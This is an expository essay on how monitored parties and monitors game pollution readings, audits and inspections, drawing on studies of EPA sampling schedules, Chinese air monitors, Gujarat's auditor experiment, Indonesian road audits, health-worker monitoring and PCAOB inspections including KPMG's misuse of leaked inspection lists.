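Satellites can provide a similar check on air pollution readings. US counties must keep particle pollution below national limits, and those that fail face stricter rules for factories and can lose highway funding. Measuring particles is expensive, so the EPA lets many sites do it only every sixth day, on dates it publishes in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around monitoring sites that measured only on some days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on measured days than on unmeasured ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had approached the limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when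 a site closed. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the schedule.

A 7% gap could determine whether a county near the limit passed. The limit for the average level of fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic meter. If a county averaged 15.7 on unmeasured days and 14.6 on measured ones, its true average would be about 15.5, but it would report 14.6 and pass.

Local governments probably helped coordinate this. Zou found that they were 10% more likely on measured days to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. The readings were accurate, so someone reviewing the paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Pollution did fall on those days, and Zou's evidence suggests that polluters mostly cut back temporarily instead of moving the emissions to other days. Residents had slightly cleaner air one day in six, but the county's pollution was measured as if that day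 were typical.

Some local governments may avoid recording bad air quality by turning off their monitors when they expect pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to shut down on days when local officials had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. They also found clusters of monitors with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas, so the practice seems uncommon, though it is not limited to one official.

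### China replaces its monitors' operators

China introduced automatic air monitors that reported in real time. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that the monitors led officials to take more action against local polluters and to choose their targets better, and that total pollution fell.

But city leaders' careers depended partly on the readings, and automation did not stop people from interfering with the air around the instruments. They often sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low.

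In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. To keep the firms independent, the environment ministry paid their costs, and each firm's stations were spread across several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities began to buy other things from the firm that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had given its monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

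After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements showed no drop. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's gain in accuracy in these cities. Anything above 100% would mean the readings were less accurate than before the reform. The contracts illustrate Tirole's point that favors work better than cash as a way to collude, since a city can always say it needed the equipment.

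The false readings also seem to have changed how officials dealt with pollution. Actions against polluting firms within 15 kilometers of a station fell relative to actions against firms farther away. Before these contracts, city leaders who wanted better readings had a reason to make nearby factories clean up, but with a contract they could get better readings without a cleanup.

### When the monitor has a number to meet

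The police officers Campbell described were monitors, since their job was to detect crimes. His law therefore applies to monitors as well as to the people they monitor, and a principal who judges monitors by a number gives them the same reasons to distort it.

Suppose the town rates an inspector by the number of faults found. A missing signature takes an hour to find and write up. A search for an unlisted stack takes 40 hours and succeeds half the time. An inspector who wants a good rating will never look for a stack, because the same 40 hours would yield 40 missing signatures. Campbell described the same problem in an employment office. When managers rated staff by cases handled, the staff held quick, useless interviews. When managers rated them by job placements, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

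Rating the inspector by the share of factories that pass is even riskier, because the inspector and the factory then want the same result. According to Bevan and Hood, this happened in the Soviet Union, where the bodies that supervised factories had an interest in the same production figures as the factories, and ignored or sometimes even encouraged gaming. Bevan and Hood suspect something similar in England, where ministers wanted to announce shorter waits and the central government did not look very hard for evidence that the figures were wrong.

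Changes in either number are also ambiguous, because fewer reported faults can mean cleaner factories or worse inspections. A known-answer test avoids this problem only while inspectors cannot recognize the planted faults, just as a review of audit files works only while auditors do not know which files the inspectorate will read.

Dividing the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest for teachers, might help here too. The town could rate one inspector by the number of paperwork errors corrected and pay another a fixed salary to look for hidden stacks. The second inspector might do very little, but would have no reason to spend the week on signatures.

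### When a measure holds up

Unpredictable checks remove one kind of gaming almost entirely. A factory that doesn't know which day the town will measure has to run its scrubber every day to be sure of passing. Because of the administrative cost, EPA did not choose its dates at random. Daily measurement also removes the opportunity, but it costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for measuring every sixth day. Bevan and Hood recommend the approach used for speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are on or exactly what speed will trigger them.

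Surprise helps only with what the check covers. An unannounced check of the English eye department's waiting times for new patients would have found that it really was meeting its target.

Using several measures can help with that problem. Campbell described Soviet nail factories that made only the largest nails when planners set a target by weight, and only the smallest when they set it by number. A factory with both targets would have to get the average size right, though it could still make a few enormous nails and many tiny ones. Campbell thought several imperfect indicators would be better than one, but acknowledged that another researcher doubted it. England's experience gives that doubt some support, since about 50 targets did not prevent gaming. Researchers also found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult intensive care.

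Like the town's air sensor, a second measure should cover something that the first one misses, and it should come from someone other than the people under scrutiny. Patient surveys, supervised retests and satellites all fit this description. They also had much lower stakes. The satellite Zou used passes overhead at about 10:30 each morning, and no county loses highway money because of what it records. If EPA used it to enforce its limits, some factories would presumably learn to delay emissions until it had passed.

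Low stakes have a drawback, though. England set the eight-minute ambulance target in 1996, but three years later some services still reached only 40% of the most urgent calls in time. Reported performance jumped after the target became a key part of the star ratings. Some of that jump was fraudulent, but probably not all of it, and a patient with a heart attack would have been worse off if the government had kept the statistics accurate by never judging services on them. The teacher in the example also did more good with a $10 bonus than with none.

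A principal can reward people on one measure and try to use a second, unrewarded measure to check whether improvement on the first is real. The principal then has to resist the temptation to reward people on the second measure, which will often be the more accurate of the two.

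## Does re-measuring what auditors report keep them honest?

Rewarding people on a second measure may be safer when they are the monitors. An auditor cannot change what a second team finds in a factory's chimney, and can reliably match those readings only by measuring carefully. Economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this for two years. A second team re-measured some of what auditors had reported, and the auditors eventually earned more if the two sets of readings agreed.

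### Audits that cost less than the tests

The Gujarat High Court created the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to visit once in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports. If a plant broke the limits, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

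*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time), but plants paid 24,000 on average, and some people said a report could cost as little as 10,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The board didn't trust the reports and gave them only a cursory review. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board was not following up on them, but lost.

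### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

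If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a second visit and an auditor invents the readings at 15 plants, there is a 96% chance that the colleges will visit at least one of them. If he invents the readings at only one plant, the chance is 20%. Re-measuring a fifth of the readings is therefore likely to catch an auditor who fabricates habitually, but it will usually miss an occasional favor to a plant.

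A single mismatch proves little because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, so the pay formula averaged the differences across nine pollutants. Rahman's contract would have required the board to alter the pollution secretly and see whether the auditor noticed. But Duflo and colleagues point out that pollution already varies enough on its own for re-measurement to serve the same purpose.

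### What the second readings found

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of the plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

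The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to protect clients would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Many auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything.

Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Suspicious clustering remained, with auditors still placing 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings. Some of that difference may reflect accurate reporting, because plants under both systems knew when the auditor, but not the colleges, would visit and could run their equipment properly for the day.

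The new system seems to have changed how auditors reported, rather than only attracting better ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit if the plant was under the new system. Extra money alone is also unlikely to explain the difference, since a richer firm could have afforded better tests at all its plants. Many of these firms were both honest and dishonest, so Plato's childhood tests of character would have had trouble sorting them.

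The same comparison is less conclusive when it uses the gap between each auditor's reading and the colleges'. That gap still shrank under the new system, but there were far fewer pairs of readings to compare, and the change could be due to chance.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment doesn't show how much each of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would probably have failed alone. If auditors had received higher fees without any re-measurement, they could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the plant. If the colleges had re-measured but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. Random assignment would not have helped much if the fee had not covered the tests.

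The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling during the first year, but it jumped when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system soon after the colleges re-measured one of their clients. If so, the fear of a second reading had some effect even on auditors whom the plants chose and paid. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

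The bonus was small compared with what some plants had to lose. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. Nearly a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity in the year before the experiment, and a plant facing such a loss would presumably pay much more than $350 for a clean report. By Tirole's condition, the bonus alone should not have kept auditors honest at the dirtiest plants. Perhaps they also feared losing their certificates, or perhaps most false reports had never involved a bribe and auditors had just been saving themselves the work.

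### Cleaner water at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, which a later summary by Duflo and colleagues describes as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the difference larger, and the estimated reduction fell by nearly half when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

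The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the ones furthest over the limits, and many of them stayed over. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per liter, and the average among plants that discharged without further treatment was 191. A plant that halved its reading from 400 to 200 would still have been at nearly seven times the limit.

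The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 50% above a limit, fewer than 10% of its responses were closure warnings or disconnections. When they found pollution more than ten times the limit, over 70% were. Auditors became more truthful about plants in general, but plants responded mainly where accurate reports were likely to lead to penalties. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

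### Village roads in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce theft without changing how auditors were chosen or paid. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. In randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

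Olken measured theft by comparing each village's accounts with an independent estimate of what its road cost. Engineers he hired dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material was in it, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. His team also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears in honest construction.

In villages told they would definitely be audited, 19.2% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labor was missing, compared with 27.7% in other villages. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his different estimates. Villages where auditors also came during construction did no better than villages where they came only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

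These villages were certain to be audited, but punishment was uncertain because most of the problems auditors found were procedural. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages. Half had not kept their expense ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for buying materials. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it is not enough to convict anyone of theft. The threat of an audit worked best in villages where the head faced re-election within two years, where the missing share fell to about 6%.

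The auditors inspected the roads as well as the books. Their ratings of the paperwork predicted how much money was missing, but surprisingly, their ratings of the roads did not. A village whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 percentage points less missing. The auditors had graded the quality of construction on a three-point scale, but the theft was in the quantity of materials and labor, since the villages reported roughly accurate prices. Olken's engineers could estimate the missing gravel because they dug for it. The result may therefore not favor paper review over fresh measurement, since a site visit is a poor check on theft unless the visitor measures what people are likely to steal.

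The auditors also did not check who got the construction jobs, and project officials who faced an audit gave more of those jobs to their relatives. Olken suggests that officials turned to this less attractive way of profiting from the project once stealing became riskier. They may instead have hired relatives to get a better road, if they trusted them to work harder. The fall in missing money is real, but it overstates the fall in corruption if some of the jobs were favors.

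Olken also tried to get villagers to do more of the monitoring. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for their spending, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference to how much money went missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers had a strong reason to notice missing pay, while any one villager had little to gain from checking the gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

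In another paper called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment and found that participation did reduce missing spending, but only where no audit was planned. They argue that people may make less effort to monitor a project if they expect an effective auditor to do it. This resembles Sagan's worry about guards who leave the job to one another, and it means the benefits of two kinds of monitoring cannot simply be added together.

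### Monitoring that wore off

Accurate monitoring results achieve little if the officials who receive them would rather not act. Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied government nurses in Udaipur, a district of the Indian state of Rajasthan. An earlier survey had found that the district's small health centers were closed 56% of the time, mostly because the nurse was absent. Seva Mandir, a local charity, gave randomly chosen centers a locked clock that the nurse had to use to stamp a register three times a day. At centers with one nurse, this requirement applied on Mondays. The health administration agreed to dock the pay of nurses who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month, and to suspend those who did so in a second month. Monitors also made unannounced visits to these centers and to others without clocks to check who was there.

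Health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, were supposed to visit every rural clinic once a month, but fewer than a quarter of clinics had received their latest monthly visit. In 18 randomly chosen districts out of 35, the government replaced the inspectors' paper forms with a phone app, in a program called Monitoring the Monitors. The app recorded the time and place of each inspection and required a photograph of the inspector with every staff member marked present. Senior officials could see the results immediately on an online dashboard. For *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) sent surveyors unannounced to 850 clinics to find out whether inspections and staff attendance had improved.

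Both programs had large effects at first.

| | With the new monitoring | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab clinics inspected in the past month, after six months | 51.9% | 25.5% |
| Punjab clinics inspected in the past month, after a year | 33.8% | 23.5% |
| Rajasthan nurses present on Mondays, May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| Rajasthan nurses present on Mondays, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

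The difference in Punjab after a year could be due to chance. The table covers only nurses who worked alone. A second group, at centers with two nurses, kept some of their improvement longer, but it had also disappeared by the summer of 2007.

In Rajasthan, the nurses' attendance fell, but their recorded absences did not rise. Instead, the nurses reported more "exempt days" for work outside the center, such as surveys and immunization, and more days when the clock was broken. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. Only the nurses' supervisors could verify the exempt days, and they were supposed to do so. Banerjee and colleagues found that the number of official meetings had not risen, but the supervisors would not share their lists of exemptions.

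Health officials could see the exemptions rising, because Seva Mandir sent graphs of them to the district's chief medical officer. The officials could hardly refuse to introduce the incentives, which the head of the district had wanted, but they also had to deal with the nurses' complaints. By accepting the exemptions, they could satisfy the nurses without openly breaking a rule, and the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anyone. J-PAL, a research network that summarized the study, concludes that supervisors will quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them. That may be too sweeping, but it fits what happened in Udaipur.

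The clocks raised nurse attendance for a few months, but the number of patients did not rise during that time. An open center had fewer than one patient at a time on average. People may have given up on the public clinics, or they may have needed longer to notice that the nurse was there.

In Punjab, more inspections did not clearly improve staff attendance, but there is some evidence that senior officials acted on problems highlighted on the dashboard. The dashboard marked a clinic in red if an inspector had found at least three of its seven staff absent, a rule that only the researchers knew. They compared clinics that had just reached this threshold with clinics that had two absences. When surveyors visited 11 to 25 days later, doctors were present at 41.3% of the highlighted clinics and 23.6% of the others. Other staff did not attend more often. The result rests on only 130 reports and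 is no longer statistically significant when clinics further from the threshold are included.

Politics also seems to have affected whether anyone acted. Highlighting a clinic raised doctors' attendance by about 36 percentage points in the third of constituencies with the closest elections, but had no apparent effect in the third with the least competition. Of the senior health officials, 44% said a politician had interfered in the past year when they tried to punish an employee. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economy of Health Worker Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2013), reported that doctors who personally knew their local member of parliament were present at about 24% of unannounced visits, compared with 44% for other doctors.

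The app cost only $17,800 to set up and $510 a month to run, and the government extended it to the whole province after the experiment. Its photographs could prove that an inspector had reached a clinic, but not that they had looked in the medicine cupboard.

### Who checks the second team?

In Gujarat, nobody re-measured what the engineering colleges reported. The colleges had no clients among the plants in the experiment, but they audited an even more polluting class of plants, which hired and paid them in the usual way. They also took most of the readings in the final survey of emissions. Faulty instruments would probably have affected plants under both systems equally, so the comparison between the two would still hold. Collusion would be more serious, because auditors under the new system had a reason to want the colleges' readings to match their own. Duflo and colleagues warn that collusion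 might develop over a longer period, since two years gave people little time to form such relationships. In China, cities found ways to do favors for the supposedly independent firms that ran their air monitors.

The other studies also relied on a temporary final layer. Olken's engineers and the surveyors in Punjab worked for researchers who wanted accurate figures and had no stake in whether a particular village or clinic looked good. Once the researchers left, the checks could continue only if someone in government also wanted accurate figures and paid for them. In Gujarat, the researchers had raised the money for the central fund themselves.

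Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to the later summary by Duflo and colleagues. In August 2025, the Indian government introduced national Environment Audit Rules, which create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance. LiveLaw's *Green Audits* reports that the rules provide for random assignment and bar auditors from working for companies they have a financial stake in or have provided other services to. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies may also hire auditors themselves to check their compliance. The rules leave fees to later government guidelines, so they do not settle whether auditors' income will depend on the companies they audit.

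Under the new rules, a government official's report prevails over an auditor's when the two conflict, provided that the official's superiors approve and someone records the reasons. This is sensible if the auditor is dishonest and the official took a careful reading, but it discards the better evidence if the official is the one who is mistaken or corrupt. A third measurement would be fairer, but it would need more staff, and in March 2025 the government told Parliament that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant.

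## What happened when company auditors got their own inspector?

The agency that will oversee India's new environmental auditors has no record yet. A permanent inspectorate has overseen American company auditors since 2003, so there are more than twenty years of evidence on how its oversight affects their work.

### From Enron to the PCAOB

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside audit firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, gave favorable opinions on the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding debts in partnerships it kept off its books. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and it soon emerged that Andersen employees had shredded documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen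 of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and practically ceased to exist. Another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted in June 2002 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month.

Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another in a program coordinated by their professional association. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and required it to inspect every firm that audits a public company. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes this as a change from self-regulation to public oversight.

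The audit firm now checks the company, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the audit firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's members, approves its budget and can review its findings. Congress can change the powers of both bodies or abolish them. The company still pays its auditor, but its board's audit committee, rather than its managers, hires the firm.

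### What the inspectors read

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that the agency reviewed parts of more than 800 audits at 171 firms in 2024. Inspectors choose from audits the firm has already finished. At firms they inspect every year, they pick about three-quarters of the audits for their risk, such as the audit of a regional bank with hard-to-value assets, and most of the rest at random. The firm has no say in the choice. But the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, explains that the PCAOB tells the firm in advance which parts of which audits it will review.

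The inspectors read the work papers, which record what the auditors tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. If they suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm. According to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 procedures, inspectors who are still concerned send a written comment, the firm may reply, and the PCAOB decides whether to include the matter in its report.

The most serious findings, in Part I.A of the report, concern audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, the auditors might have accepted a company's sales forecast without testing whether its assumptions were reasonable. Part I.B covers other breaches of the auditing rules, and Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence. Part II contains criticisms of the firm's system of quality control, which stay secret if the firm addresses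 them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The report identifies each company only by a letter and usually its industry, so investors can learn that a firm's audit of a bank was deficient without learning which bank it was.

Inspectors mostly review the auditor's paperwork, with some help from the interviews. Suppose an auditor counts the stock in a client's warehouse and files the count sheet. An inspector may notice that the auditor counted too few shelves. But if the client had trucked in goods from another warehouse the night before, the sheet would look fine. The inspectors have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they cannot check for themselves. The PCAOB acknowledges that when it finds an audit deficient, it often cannot tell whether the company's accounts are wrong.

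Audit firms often respond to a Part I.A finding by doing the missing work, which sometimes leads the company to correct its accounts. But according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently those of the six largest firms, led to a correction. Perhaps most deficiencies are harmless, but the firm doing the extra work also signed the original opinion and so has a reason to hope it was right.

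### Why the deficiency rate is hard to interpret

The usual measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a Part I.A finding. The table combines the PCAOB's earlier figures with those in Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The Big Four are Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers.

| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
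|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

The Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

These changes could reflect the quality of audits or which audits the inspectors chose. In 2024 the PCAOB expected to report Part I.A findings in about 37% of the audits it had chosen for risk and 19% of those it had chosen at random. At those rates, raising the random share from 15% to 30% would lower the combined rate from 34% to 32% without any audit getting better. The mix did change in 2019, when risk-based choices at annually inspected firms fell to 71% of the total from 85% in 2018, according to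 the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). The PCAOB warns in *U.S. Triennial Firms Inspection Data* that its samples are not representative and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms.

Inspectors can also become stricter or more lenient. The PCAOB associates the rise in deficiencies with the pandemic, but it also had a new chair, Erica Williams, from January 2022. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the board imposed 76% of its total monetary penalties to date in auditing cases during her three and a half years in office. If her inspectors were equally tough, they might have found more deficiencies in audits of the same quality. But the Big Four's deficiency rate fell in 2024, while she was still chair.

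The drop in 2025 is the hardest to explain. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions it in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The Big Four's combined rate fell to 8% in 2025, but would have been between 14% and 17% if their earlier trend had continued. Kramer puts the odds of chance alone producing that drop at about 1 in 14,000.

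Firms can challenge a draft report with the board, then ask the SEC to review the final version before it is published. Both steps are confidential. Kramer noticed that the Big Four's 2024 reports all had the same date, but their 2025 reports had three dates spread over nine weeks. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed, though he admits this is speculation.

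There is some evidence against this. Thomson Reuters reported that preliminary results for the largest firms were already improving under an acting chair, before the current chair took office in February 2026. The largest drop was among the US firms outside the Big Four that are inspected every year, which presumably have less political influence. That pattern probably would not have appeared if the board were sparing only its most powerful firms, but it could reflect either more lenient inspections in general or a real improvement in audits. When the PCAOB published its overall results in October 2026, its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said it was still working to identify the causes.

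### Do inspections improve audits?

The deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, so researchers have looked for other signs of improvement. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect foreign auditors whose clients trade on American markets, but some governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their reported earnings less. The benefit appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

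Some of those measures are more reliable than others. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compares the measures researchers use with the PCAOB's confidential findings on individual audits. Several matched, but audits with warnings about a client's survival had more deficiencies, not fewer. Some auditors may issue the warning to protect themselves instead of doing better work. This weakens one of Lamoreaux's three results, but not necessarily the other two.

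*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) studied American firms. A company's internal controls are the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve each entry. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these controls must issue an adverse opinion. Adverse opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look closely at audits of internal controls.

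DeFond and Lennox tested whether firms issued more adverse opinions after a critical inspection report, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. They estimated that a firm with one of the lowest deficiency rates (the 10th percentile) would later give adverse opinions to 2.0% of its clients, compared with 5.2% for a firm with one of the highest (the 90th percentile).

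DeFond and Lennox found that the criticized firms became more likely to issue adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated, which suggests that they were finding real weaknesses rather than just issuing adverse opinions more freely out of nervousness. Issuing more adverse opinions also did not lead to a better inspection report later, so it would have been a poor way to manipulate the inspections. Audit fees rose too, at least at the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work. The firms with critical reports were not a random group, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, but each of the obvious alternative explanations fits the results less well.

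Gipper and colleagues tested whether inspections made investors trust company accounts more. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should react more strongly when it announces unexpected profits. The PCAOB first inspected different auditors at different times, taking three years to reach all the small American ones, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. The reaction to earnings news grew after inspections started, mainly for profitable companies. This measures trust rather than accuracy, and investors can trust the wrong accounts. Still, it would be surprising if they had become more confident just as audits were getting worse.

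### Audits that nobody inspects

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that auditors will put more effort into the work that inspectors read and less into everything else. There is little direct evidence on whether they do. DeFond and Lennox found improvement in the area the inspectors had targeted, but did not show whether other areas suffered. The higher fees suggest that auditors did not take all of the extra effort from other parts of the audit.

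The PCAOB deliberately inspects some parts of audits that it has rarely examined. It found deficiencies in 14% of these in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. These rates aren't directly comparable to the overall rate, which was 38% in 2024, because an audit counts toward the overall rate if any of its inspected parts has a serious deficiency. If inspectors looked at five parts of each audit and each had an independent 10% chance of being deficient, 41% of audits would have at least one deficiency. The rarely examined parts also tend to be simpler. The figures make it unlikely that auditors neglect these parts wholesale, but a modest shift of effort away from them could easily go undetected.

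Audits chosen at random are a better guide to uninspected audits than those chosen for risk. The share of randomly chosen audits with Part I.A findings fell from 39% in 2023 to 19% in 2024, while the share among audits chosen for risk fell only from 40% to 37%. If firms had been moving their best people to the audits most likely to be inspected, the risky audits should have improved more. The comparison is rough because inspectors look for different risks each year. Even after the improvement, almost one in five randomly chosen audits lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion.

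Inspections also seem to help companies that the PCAOB has no power over. Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* examines foreign companies that are not subject to American rules but share an auditor with companies that are. Their reporting improved after the PCAOB inspected that auditor, probably because the auditor changed its methods or training for all its clients.

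In Gujarat, by contrast, the same audit firms reported accurately at some plants and falsely at others. They knew which plants belonged to the new system. An American auditor does not normally know during an audit whether inspectors will choose that audit, so the safest course is to do every audit as if they will. A firm that could find out in advance would have less reason to do every audit that way.

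### KPMG obtains the list

According to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019), PCAOB employees who wanted jobs at KPMG leaked information to the firm about upcoming inspections. The hope of a job is one of the favors that Tirole thought were more common than cash bribes.

According to the SEC's order, KPMG staff obtained the list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2016. They reviewed and revised work papers for some of those audits after the firm had already issued its opinions, and KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. Staff obtained the list again in 2017, but colleagues found out and told the firm's leaders before anyone had changed the relevant papers. *Chief Investment Officer* reported that the senior people involved belonged to the group that oversaw KPMG's own quality control.

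Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and 300 of its audits are deficient. If the PCAOB inspects 50 audits at random, it will find about 15 deficient ones, a rate of 30%. If the firm knows which 50 the PCAOB will inspect, it can repair those 15 files and bring its measured rate down to zero. The other 285 audits remain deficient, and investors may already have relied on the opinions in all 300. A plant that runs its scrubber only when the auditor visits is gaming oversight in the same way, but here the auditor was gaming its own inspector, as Campbell's law would predict.

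In June 2019, KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams and manipulated the results. An earlier SEC order had required some of those exams as a remedy for a previous failure.

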